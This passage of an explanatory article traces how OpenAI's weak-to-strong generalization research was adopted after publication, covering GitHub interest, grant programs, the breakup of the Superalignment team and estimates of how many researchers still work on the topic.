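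OpenAI's code had 2,529 stars on GitHub in January 2026, according to SourcePulse's profile of the repository, *weak-to-strong by openai*. Stars, which work much like bookmarks, show that people noticed the code, but not that anyone ran it. Researchers can also copy the files without leaving a star.

### Grants and the end of the Superalignment team

In the preview talk, Burns announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, along with $7 million in grants. OpenAI never offered the prizes. It moved the money into a broader program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, launched with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The program had $10 million for research on superhuman AI. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for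 computing and research.

OpenAI's $10 million grant program listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its topics, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight. OpenAI did not break the money down by topic in its announcement, so the $10 million can't be counted as spending on weak-to-strong generalization. The sum also indicates how much OpenAI wanted others to take up the work, not how much they did.

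A grant from an unconnected funder is a small but more direct sign of interest. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, supports a project by Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI. The project applies weak-to-strong generalization to games such as chess and Go, where programs already play better than any person. This would extend the idea to superhuman abilities, which the original experiments did not cover.

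OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which created the experiment, in mid-2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the company dissolved the team in May 2024, five months after the paper, when team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

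Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, so the breakup is not evidence that the experiment had failed. But it scattered the group best placed to repeat the measurements on later OpenAI models. Outsiders could follow the procedure, but most of their work had to start with new measurements because they didn't have OpenAI's models.

### Who still works on it

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. The tenfold range suggests that this is a rough guess. The review lists four outputs for the topic, including the paper by Goel and colleagues and the debate paper by Lang and colleagues. One of the other two appears from its title to be about scalable oversight.

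That list leaves out much of the work from 2025, such as the selective-label method, the tests on shifted images and several of the theorems. Many of the researchers who did this work are in machine learning theory or computer vision and may not think of themselves as safety researchers. The estimate could therefore be fair for people who study weak-to-strong generalization as alignment research but far too low for everyone who publishes on it.

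Some of the original team continued with related work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Burns and Leike as co-authors of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which also aims to bring out what a model knows, but without a supervisor's labels. Its first author, Jiaxin Wen, then led Anthropic's automated study, with Leike and Kirchner among the co-authors. The best-known recent use of the three-model procedure is therefore partly the work of people who designed it. Their return to it after changing companies suggests that they still found it useful, but adoption by researchers who did not help design it, such as Goel and colleagues, is stronger evidence of influence.
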